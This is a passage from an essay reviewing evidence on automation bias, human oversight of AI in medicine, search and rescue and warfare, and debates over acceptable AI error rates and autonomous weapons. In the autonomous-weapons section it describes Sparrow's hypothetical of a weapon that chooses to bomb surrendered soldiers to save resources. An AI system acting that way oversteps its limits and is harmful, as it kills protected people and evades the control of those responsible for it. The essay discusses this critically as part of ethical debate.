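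The experiment was small, and the test set had far more cancers and software errors than ordinary screening. Hall (2026) writes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had little practice with the software. With more practice, they might learn where it fails or come to trust it more because it is usually right.

Other recent experiments have used errors that are harder to spot. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI system's grades by one category, so the wrong advice stayed plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that readers in a study from Milan followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

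Radiologists in real screening can also be too sceptical. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, software read each mammogram alongside two radiologists, and radiologists then discussed the flagged cases. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged only by the software. Cancer was found in 3.4% of the women recalled after a single radiologist's flag and 22% of those recalled after a flag from the software alone. This suggests that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence to act on the software's flag than on a colleague's. The 22% does not apply to the women flagged only by the software whom they did not recall, because those they did recall were probably the most suspicious cases.

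A second reader may also add less when the first reader is AI rather than a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI and radiologists had almost the same sensitivity as first readers, 83.6% and 84.3%. A second radiologist then made the final decision, which raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points to 85.2% where AI had read first, and by 6.4 points to 90.7% where a radiologist had. The confidence interval for the AI's own sensitivity ran from 76% to 91%, so chance may explain much of the difference.

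### Doctors who receive diagnostic advice

Early evidence on diagnosis was mixed. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital two minutes for each of 16 written cases. Half of the physicians also received a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system. The researchers chose the cases so that the list included the right diagnosis in only eight of them. Physicians with the list were right 84% of the time when it included the correct diagnosis and 31% of the time when it didn't, compared with 73% and 39% for physicians without the list on the same cases. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and they did equally well across all 16 cases.

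*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a further analysis by the same researchers, found that in cases where the AI's list was wrong, 56% of the diagnoses physicians gave were on the list. The list accounted for only about 15 percentage points of that figure, because physicians who never saw it gave many of the same wrong diagnoses.

Chatbots present their advice in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to notice. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly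 lower for diagnostic reasoning. The trial's 2025 preprint reported a difference of 14 percentage points.

The course evidently did not protect them fully. But the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice, because the comparison group received good advice, which may have raised its scores.

Written cases with planted errors may also exaggerate the problem, since in a clinic the advice is usually better and doctors can question the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers found that a classifier did little better than chance at identifying, from doctors' notes, which consultations the chatbot had assisted. They conclude that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The result is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how many of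 the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

### Skill after routine use of AI

Checking also depends on skills that people may lose if software does the work for them. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible polyps. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

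Before doctors became used to working with AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the same share of patients had adenomas in both periods, doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer of the patients who had them.

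This was an observational before-and-after study, so it cannot establish that AI caused the fall. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed, and the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the software. It also cannot distinguish lost skill from lost attention. A doctor who has come to expect a box around each polyp may look less carefully when the software is off, and might recover quickly with practice. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then examine all of them without it. MASAI could not answer the question for mammography because its radiologists kept practising reading without software.

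People may also pick up a system's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The errors did not decline as participants classified more images without it, and the bias spread to ambiguous images. If the same happens in hospitals, withdrawing a faulty tool would not immediately end the errors it caused.

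### Simulated attacks and aircraft identification

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

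| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. In the other half of the rounds, the robot agreed with participants and almost nobody changed their answer, so overall accuracy in the laboratory fell by only about nine percentage points. Participants were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

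The participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the advice was worthless. They were also unsure of themselves, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than they were. It is reasonable to follow a machine that you expect to be more accurate than you, but the participants were wrong to expect this of a robot with no record of success.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst. They changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn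 conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

However, changing an answer can be the right decision, because the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. In the practice rounds, participants got only 53% right, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

Military personnel may behave differently from civilians at this task, although Horowitz and Kahn originally saw no reason to expect this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answer 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. Cadets did so nearly twice as often when told the adviser was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing,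 but the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain this. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had more reason to keep their own answers. Also, the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025.

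Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then asked them how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their choice. Most of them changed it again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The question had no correct answer, so the experiment measured how much the advice influenced cadets, not whether it led them into error.

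None of these experiments tested serving crews, and their results could be too high or too low for a real command post. Trained operators know their task and may have seen the system fail, which should make them harder to mislead. But Holbrook and colleagues let people think for as long as they liked, while officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system. The 58% is therefore not an estimate of how often an officer would defer to targeting software. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with military, police and emergency medical staff.

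### Search and rescue

Comparable experiments with search-and-rescue operators are scarce. The simulated search by Barr and colleagues comes closest, but they did not test whether operators would reject a false detection or notice a person the AI had missed.

In laboratory visual search tasks, people overlook more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), accurate computer prompts reduce this effect in mammography tasks, while inaccurate ones lead people to miss more cancers. A search and rescue volunteer who has just dismissed several hundred alarms that showed red rocks may similarly dismiss one that shows a jacket. How often this happens is unknown. Volunteers have much less practice than radiologists, but they can send a drone back for another look.

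### When people and AI do better together

A tool that occasionally misleads people may still help them on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

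When people outperformed the AI, combining the two tended to beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make its results worse. Combining them also typically worsened results on tasks in which people chose between options, as in diagnosis and targeting, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

Gaube and colleagues define synergy as human–AI performance that exceeds that of either alone, and treat it as the most demanding goal of oversight. It requires people to reject the AI's errors and accept its correct output. A 2024 trial shows how people can fail to accept correct output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage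 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it gained almost nothing from its better performance.

Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work that suggests larger gains when doctors are trained in AI. In mammography, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists distinguished 75 cancers from 75 healthy cases more accurately with AI. This is compatible with the findings of Taib and colleagues, who deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong. Where such cases are rare, the software's help with the others can outweigh the harm.

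A hospital should compare doctors who use the software with the option it would otherwise choose, whether that is doctors alone or the software alone. For some tasks, adding a doctor may not improve on the software alone.

### Tested remedies

The most common proposal is for people to make their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is not enough by itself, because everyone in the drone and aircraft experiments did so and many still changed their answers. Harada and colleagues report that most of the senior doctors formed their own diagnosis first, while most interns read the AI's list first. Interns took all their diagnoses from the list's wrong suggestions in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for the most senior doctors. The order may not explain this difference, because the senior doctors also knew more medicine and the study did not assign the order at random.

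A first judgement offers more protection if people can't drop it just because the software disagrees. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the median reader found about ten of the 14 cancers without the software and five or six with it. If readers had recorded their findings first and needed a colleague's agreement to withdraw one, they might have avoided most of that drop. This would also mean recalling more healthy women. Germany's PRAIM study used a similar order for its safety-net alerts.

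Another remedy is to tell people how far to trust each answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice on three contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

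That is about half the loss from bad advice in the earlier trial of 44 physicians, although the chatbot and the participants differed. The newer trial does not show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light was responsible. The traffic light is also AI output, so if the rating models make the same error as the chatbot, a green light would give physicians another reason to accept that error.

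Explanations help less reliably. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged people to check the output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

Planted test cases have less direct evidence behind them. In the 2025 work on rare targets, people missed fewer targets after receiving false but plausible feedback about their error rates. Planted cases could provide real feedback instead, and would make errors less rare. Suppose software wrongly passes one image in 1,000 and a reader checks 1,000 images a week. Planting four errors a week would raise the number the reader sees from one to five. After ten weeks, the hospital would have results from 40 planted errors for that reader. If the reader had missed 60% of them, their true miss rate would probably be within about 15 percentage points of 60%.

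Such a test measures the reader, so hospitals also need to test the software. Hall quotes an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, in which the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly evaluate its AI on a separate set of representative cases. An update to the software or the mammography machine could introduce errors that readers no longer expect.

The evidence for limiting workload is mostly indirect. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, harder rounds, with less time or more of the aircraft hidden, made people about 3.4 percentage points more likely to change their answers. But none of the experiments described here tested whether capping the number of cases per person helps people catch more errors.

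Whoever sets a limit should also allow for the extra time that more prompts take. AuntMinnie reports that the British readers took a median of 25 seconds over a mammogram with no prompts and 34 seconds over one with four or more. Those times work out to 144 and about 106 mammograms an hour. A quota based on the faster pace would leave readers short of time on the images with the most prompts to check.

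## Whether AI should be allowed fewer errors than people

Human reviewers catch only some of a machine's errors, so someone still has to decide how many errors the machine may make. Many people would allow it fewer errors than they allow a human doing the same job.

### What people say they accept

A hospital radiology department in Copenhagen introduced software that grades knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, and it misclassified the first patient. The team had not decided how often the software could be wrong, so they polled colleagues at a morning conference in February 2022. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 44 staff polled would accept errors in an average of 11.3% of cases from people and 6.8% from AI. The software had erred in 13% of cases in an earlier validation, and human readers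 in 10% to 14% in a controlled study. The staff's limit for people was therefore fairly realistic, but neither the software nor the human readers would have met their limit for AI.

This was an informal phone poll in one department that knew AI well. Secretaries and administrators could vote alongside radiologists, and everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. The questions didn't distinguish misses from false alarms. The researchers excluded one person, who would have allowed a 30% error rate for people and 80% for AI. Including that person would narrow the gap from 4.5 to about 3.3 percentage points, and a rough recalculation from the published figures suggests the gap would no longer be statistically significant.

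*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) collected replies from 632 eye, skin and radiology specialists and trainees in Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 64.1% wanted AI used for screening to make fewer errors than the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of AI that helps a specialist reach a diagnosis. Few of those invited replied (5.1% in radiology), so people with strong views may be over-represented.

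Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues (2022), in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern among surgeons in Germany. Of the 148 who answered, 45% wanted screening software to do at least as well as a specialist with more than 15 years' experience, and 64% wanted the same of software used for treatment decisions.

It may be reasonable to demand more of software that a specialist supervises than of software that screens patients, because advice no better than the specialist's own judgement adds little, whereas an average screening tool can still help people who would otherwise have no examination. Wanting new software to beat the average doctor isn't necessarily a double standard, because replacing a working arrangement costs money and carries its own risks.

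Patients in another study cared much less about who makes the decision. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked people, most of whom had a disease that damages central vision, to rank 13 versions of a service that reads eye scans. The versions differed in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), speed, whether a person or AI read the scan first, and whether a person or AI then checked the result. Among the 181 people who finished, the error rate accounted for 34.4% of the importance they gave to the four features, a second check for 33.6%, speed for 21.1% and whether a person or AI read the scan first for 10.9%. They liked a check by AI almost as much as a check by a person.

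The participants were volunteers recruited mainly through a charity newsletter, and more than half of those who started did not finish. The percentages also depend on the options offered. Error rates would probably have mattered less if they had ranged only from 5% to 6%.

Interviews suggest that people still react differently once an error has happened. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women accepted radiologists' mistakes much more readily than AI's, because they thought people naturally err and technology should not. Several heart patients in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* also said they would be more understanding of a doctor's error. These findings are compatible with the macular study, since someone can resent a machine's mistake more than a person's and still choose the service that makes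 fewer mistakes.

Error rates also influence opinions about weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. That survey did not vary the weapon's accuracy, but *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka) did. It asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for an attack on a suspected insurgent camp in a village.

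When given no information about errors, only 7% of participants preferred the autonomous drone to the human-piloted one. The study's odds ratios imply that about 13% preferred it when both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and about 60% when it was modestly less likely to do so. A larger advantage made no significant difference beyond that, so about a third still preferred a human pilot who would make more mistakes. A separate group, given no figures, guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55% of the time and the piloted one 37%. Much of the initial opposition may therefore come from expecting autonomous drones to make more errors. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about the risk of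 misidentifying targets.

### Repeated faults, unfamiliar errors and unclear responsibility

Surveys can't settle whether a stricter limit for machines is justified. One argument for it, which two of the Swedish women raised, is that a fault in software can repeat across thousands of cases. Suppose that out of 1,000 cancers a year, a group of 100 doctors would miss 100 on average, and so would a single program used in their place. The doctors have different weaknesses, so their total stays near 100. The program might miss 79 in 19 years out of 20 and 500 in the other, after a faulty update. Those 500 late diagnoses could overwhelm the hospitals that have to treat them.

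A health service could reasonably ask for a lower average in return for accepting that risk, but a lower average wouldn't prevent the bad year. Introducing updates gradually, monitoring results and using more than one product would do more to prevent one. Repeated faults are also easier to fix, because correcting the program once corrects it everywhere, whereas no hospital can retrain 100 doctors overnight.

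Another argument is that machines make unfamiliar errors. This can be useful when a person also reads a scan, because each may notice what the other missed, but it is a problem when the software works alone and overlooks a tumour that any radiologist would have seen. If the machine's errors are more harmful, however, a regulator should measure the harm instead of simply demanding fewer errors. *Paper to Pixels* describes software that scores tests for neglect, a condition in which patients fail to notice one side of their surroundings. By the strictest count, the software was right in as few as 75% of cases on some tests. Its errors changed the diagnosis of only seven patients, however, so its diagnostic accuracy was 93%.

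Unclear responsibility is a weaker reason for a lower error limit for AI. Specialists surveyed by Scheetz and colleagues ranked liability for machine error among their greatest concerns, and *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* found that 71% of people thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions that involve AI. But reducing the error rate can't settle who is responsible for the errors that remain. Even if software harms only one patient a year, that patient needs someone to answer for it. A contract or a law can settle who that is. The maker of IDx-DR, for example, took on liability.

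Lack of evidence is a better reason to demand fewer errors from AI. If doctors are known to miss 12% of cancers and new software misses 10 out of 100 in a trial, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. For the usual 95% confidence interval to fall entirely below 12%, the software could miss no more than five of the 100 cancers, but it could miss nearly 100 in a trial with 1,000. A regulator can therefore fairly demand a better score from new software in a small trial, provided that the extra margin shrinks as evidence accumulates. A new kind of human examiner with no track record should face the same test.

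### The cost of refusing a better system

Rejecting software that is better than current practice also leads to deaths. Suppose a region has 1,000 detectable cancers a year. Doctors miss 120, the available software would miss 100, and a regulator will only approve software that misses no more than 60. If developers need three years to reach that limit, doctors will miss 20 more cancers a year than the software would have, or 60 in total. People are unlikely to blame the regulator for these, because they look like ordinary missed cancers.

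The strict limit could still be worthwhile if it makes developers improve their software faster. The better version would catch 40 more cancers a year than the current one, so the limit makes up for the delay only if it brings that version forward by more than a year and a half. A regulator might do better to approve the current software for a fixed period and require an improvement before renewal, which would avoid the delay and keep the pressure on developers.

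Lenskjold and colleagues themselves conclude that AI need not always have a lower error limit than people, if it meets reasonable standards and helps short-staffed departments. They also ask whether slightly worse accuracy is acceptable in return for less work. The answer depends on how doctors use the time saved, as it does with the readings saved in MASAI.

### The responsibility argument against autonomous weapons

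Some philosophers argue that no error rate could justify letting a machine decide to kill. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The weapon acts for reasons and has accurate information about the situation, so the bombing is not a malfunction in the usual sense. A person who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

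Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their families can't find out who killed them or why. Three candidates could take responsibility for the bombing, and he rejects each:

- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and they can't control or predict the choices of a machine that learns from experience.
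- The commander sent the weapon but did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it becomes to blame the commander for its choice.
- The machine can't be responsible unless punishment could make it suffer in a morally serious way. A machine of which that was true would deserve the same concern as a soldier, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to act beyond their commanders' control but not enough to bear full responsibility.

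Requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a time, but Sparrow doubts that the requirement would last. Combat keeps getting faster, enemies can jam the link to the operator, and an army that waits for approval would be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. He adds that part of the problem remains even with approval if a pilot depends on an AI system's description of the target.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use Sparrow's child-soldier comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for killings by the children he armed, even though he did not control each one. Someone who leaves a learner driver alone with a car is negligent, and commanders and politicians who deploy a weapon that is not competent enough are likewise responsible for the result. This reply is convincing for a weapon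 with known error rates, because the commander has accepted a known risk. Sparrow allows that existing weapons may be similar enough to artillery for the commander to take responsibility.

Even so, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible in practice, and autonomy is not the only cause. People ordered the strike on the school in Minab, yet the Pentagon held back its findings for months.

### A tolerance level for weapons

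Simpson and Müller propose to treat an autonomous weapon like a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to a required reliability, which the authors call its tolerance level. If it collapses because someone put too much sand in the concrete, someone is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is, because a stronger bridge would have wasted resources needed elsewhere. Similarly, a weapon might kill some civilians without anyone being to blame, if everyone involved met a morally adequate standard.

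People who cross a bridge benefit from it, but the civilians whom a weapon endangers do not seem to benefit from the weapon. An army that replaces soldiers with machines makes its own side safer and may shift the risk to the other side's civilians. To test whether this is unfair, Simpson and Müller compare four policies for 20 million people, each of whom starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. They take policies E and F from the philosopher James Lenman.

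| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, for the sake of the others. Policy G also treats people unequally, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G, with soldiers at no risk and civilians at reduced risk. They prefer H where possible, but autonomous weapons would protect their own side's soldiers more than the other side's civilians.

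They therefore require the weapon to endanger the other side's civilians less than an all-human force would, and as little as technology allows. The weapon does not need a perfect record.

This answers the claim that no error rate is ever acceptable, but only if the war would have been fought anyway. If an army attacks more often because its own soldiers are safe, civilians could face more danger even though each attack is more accurate. The average can also hide a greater risk to one group. A weapon that halves civilian deaths overall but mistakes farm machinery for rocket launchers might double the danger to farmers, who could reasonably object.

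### The dignity argument and Arkin's reply

The dignity argument would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that people have a moral and legal duty not to hand lethal decisions to unsupervised machines. Heyns (2013) brought similar concerns to the United Nations in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. According to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013), he said that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. Human Rights Watch adds that algorithms reduce their targets to data points. On this view, a weapon should kill someone only if another person has understood what killing them means and could have decided against it.

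Critics reply that the victim may not care whether a human or a machine fired, but would care a great deal about a lower chance of being hit by mistake. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges arguments that depend on weapons not being human, including the claim that a decision to kill requires someone who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. A drone pilot at a desk risks little, and an artillery crew may never see the people it kills. The objection would also apply to some killings that people approve. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is a man, as one described doing with Lavender's targets, hardly considers the value of that man's life.

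In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) later tried to explain what is disrespectful about killing by machine, while accepting that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings. One difficulty is that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, which can change. In a survey by Rosendorf and colleagues, 41% of Americans thought being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a drone pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. Most people could be wrong about dignity, so the survey doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the argument harder to present as the public's own objection.

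The roboticist Ronald Arkin responds to critics of autonomous weapons by arguing that human soldiers often break the law of war, and that a machine only needs to behave better than they do. A machine doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, can combine many sensors, and feels no fear or anger. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, refusing them would be like refusing the better cancer software.

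One factual rejoinder comes from Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, who doubts that machines will distinguish civilians from fighters well enough. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to treating reliability as one simple measure. This objection weakens confident claims on either side, because a weapon might be better than soldiers at recognising tanks but worse at recognising surrender.

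*Crimes of Dispassion* disputes the assumption that killing without emotion is more humane. It argues that autonomous weapons would dehumanise both their users and their targets, and make killing more routine. Anger causes some atrocities, but compassion and disgust prevent others. A soldier may refuse an order to fire on prisoners, whereas a machine built to obey that order would carry it out. Arkin's comparison therefore gives little reassurance unless the army using the weapons wants to follow the law.

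The comparison also leaves out other options. Asaro would put the research into helping human decision-makers behave more ethically. Software could, for example, warn a soldier that a target may be a civilian, or block the shot, without selecting targets itself. If that prevented as many mistakes as an autonomous weapon would, the only reasons left to remove the person would be speed, cost or the soldier's safety.

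*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* places the burden on opponents of a ban to show that the weapons can comply with the law of war, and on supporters to establish their other reasons for a ban, such as dignity. This seems fair, because the people who want to deploy a weapon can test it, and a moral objection that would rule out even a perfect weapon needs more support than an intuition.

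### Dignity in diagnosis and rescue

The dignity argument is much weaker when a machine is used to help people rather than kill them. Eye-screening software reduces a patient to data, but so does a blood test, and few people find that degrading. In the survey of radiology patients, 93% thought it important to be treated as a person. A clinic can still do that when software reads the scan, by explaining the result, answering questions and offering a human opinion.

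Search software is further still from a decision to kill. When it overlooks a hiker, it has failed to detect someone, not judged whether the hiker's life is worth saving. Triage is closer to such a decision, because a low priority can mean that an injured person dies while others get help. But medics already rank casualties with scores and checklists when they can't save everyone. If a robot ranks them more accurately, insisting on a human ranking for the sake of dignity would sacrifice some casualties to a principle meant to protect them. Casualties still have a claim to ranking rules that people chose openly.

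### Differences that could justify different limits

If being a machine is not in itself a reason for a stricter limit, other features of the situation, such as consent, might be. Someone who knows a program's error rate may choose to accept it in return for a quick result, but nobody else could fairly make that choice for them. That doesn't mean people who can't consent must always have a stricter limit. Rescuers can't ask a lost hiker for consent, but they can reasonably assume the hiker wants the search most likely to succeed. Simpson and Müller give the example of a dam that might collapse but still makes the villagers below less likely to drown. Consent matters most when a system increases someone's risk, and it means little if they haven't been told the error rate.

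A stronger principle is that the limit on errors should depend on who benefits from the system and who bears its errors. Simpson and Müller imagine a world in which only Toads drive and all the other animals walk. The walkers risk being run over and get nothing in return, so they can demand more from the Toads than drivers could demand from one another. Similarly, if a hospital buys slightly less accurate software to save money, patients bear the extra missed diagnoses. A stricter limit is justified whenever those who choose the system gain from it and others suffer its mistakes, unless those others also end up safer.

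Reversibility matters too, but the threshold formula already includes it in the harm assigned to each error, so regulators shouldn't count it twice. It also varies between errors in the same setting. In search and rescue, an unnecessary visit wastes an hour, while a missed hiker may be dead by morning. An error is reversible only if someone is likely to discover it in time.

Lack of time can justify removing human approval, but it does not make an additional error less harmful. It can justify accepting more errors only when waiting would also cause harm, as when a missile is ten seconds away, and only if the people in charge did not create the shortage themselves. An army that produces target lists faster than its officers can read them could slow down, so it can't use the rush to excuse more mistakes.

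Past error rates are less informative when an adversary is trying to cause errors. Enemy soldiers can disguise a launcher or make a civilian vehicle look like a target, whereas a tumour doesn't adapt to the software used to detect it. People can be deceived too, but a trick that fools one copy of a program may fool every copy. This justifies testing the system against people who are trying to deceive it, and requiring a larger margin between its test results and the required limit. It doesn't show that a civilian's death is more or less acceptable because an enemy caused the mistake. The same problem can arise outside war, as when the police in Weitefeld were searching for someone who had reason to hide.

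The last difference is what would happen without the system. The eye-screening software helps patients who would otherwise have no examination, but it could mean worse care for those who already see an excellent specialist. This is a good reason to set different error limits, even for the same product in two clinics. Sellers can misuse this argument by comparing the product with no examination when the realistic alternative is a person using the same software. In war, the alternative to using an autonomous weapon may be not attacking.

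The comparison can also change after a system is in use. If a hospital stops training radiologists because it has software, the shortage will eventually make the software look better than the alternative, however many errors the software makes. A regulator should therefore compare the software with the care the hospital could have provided if it had kept training people.
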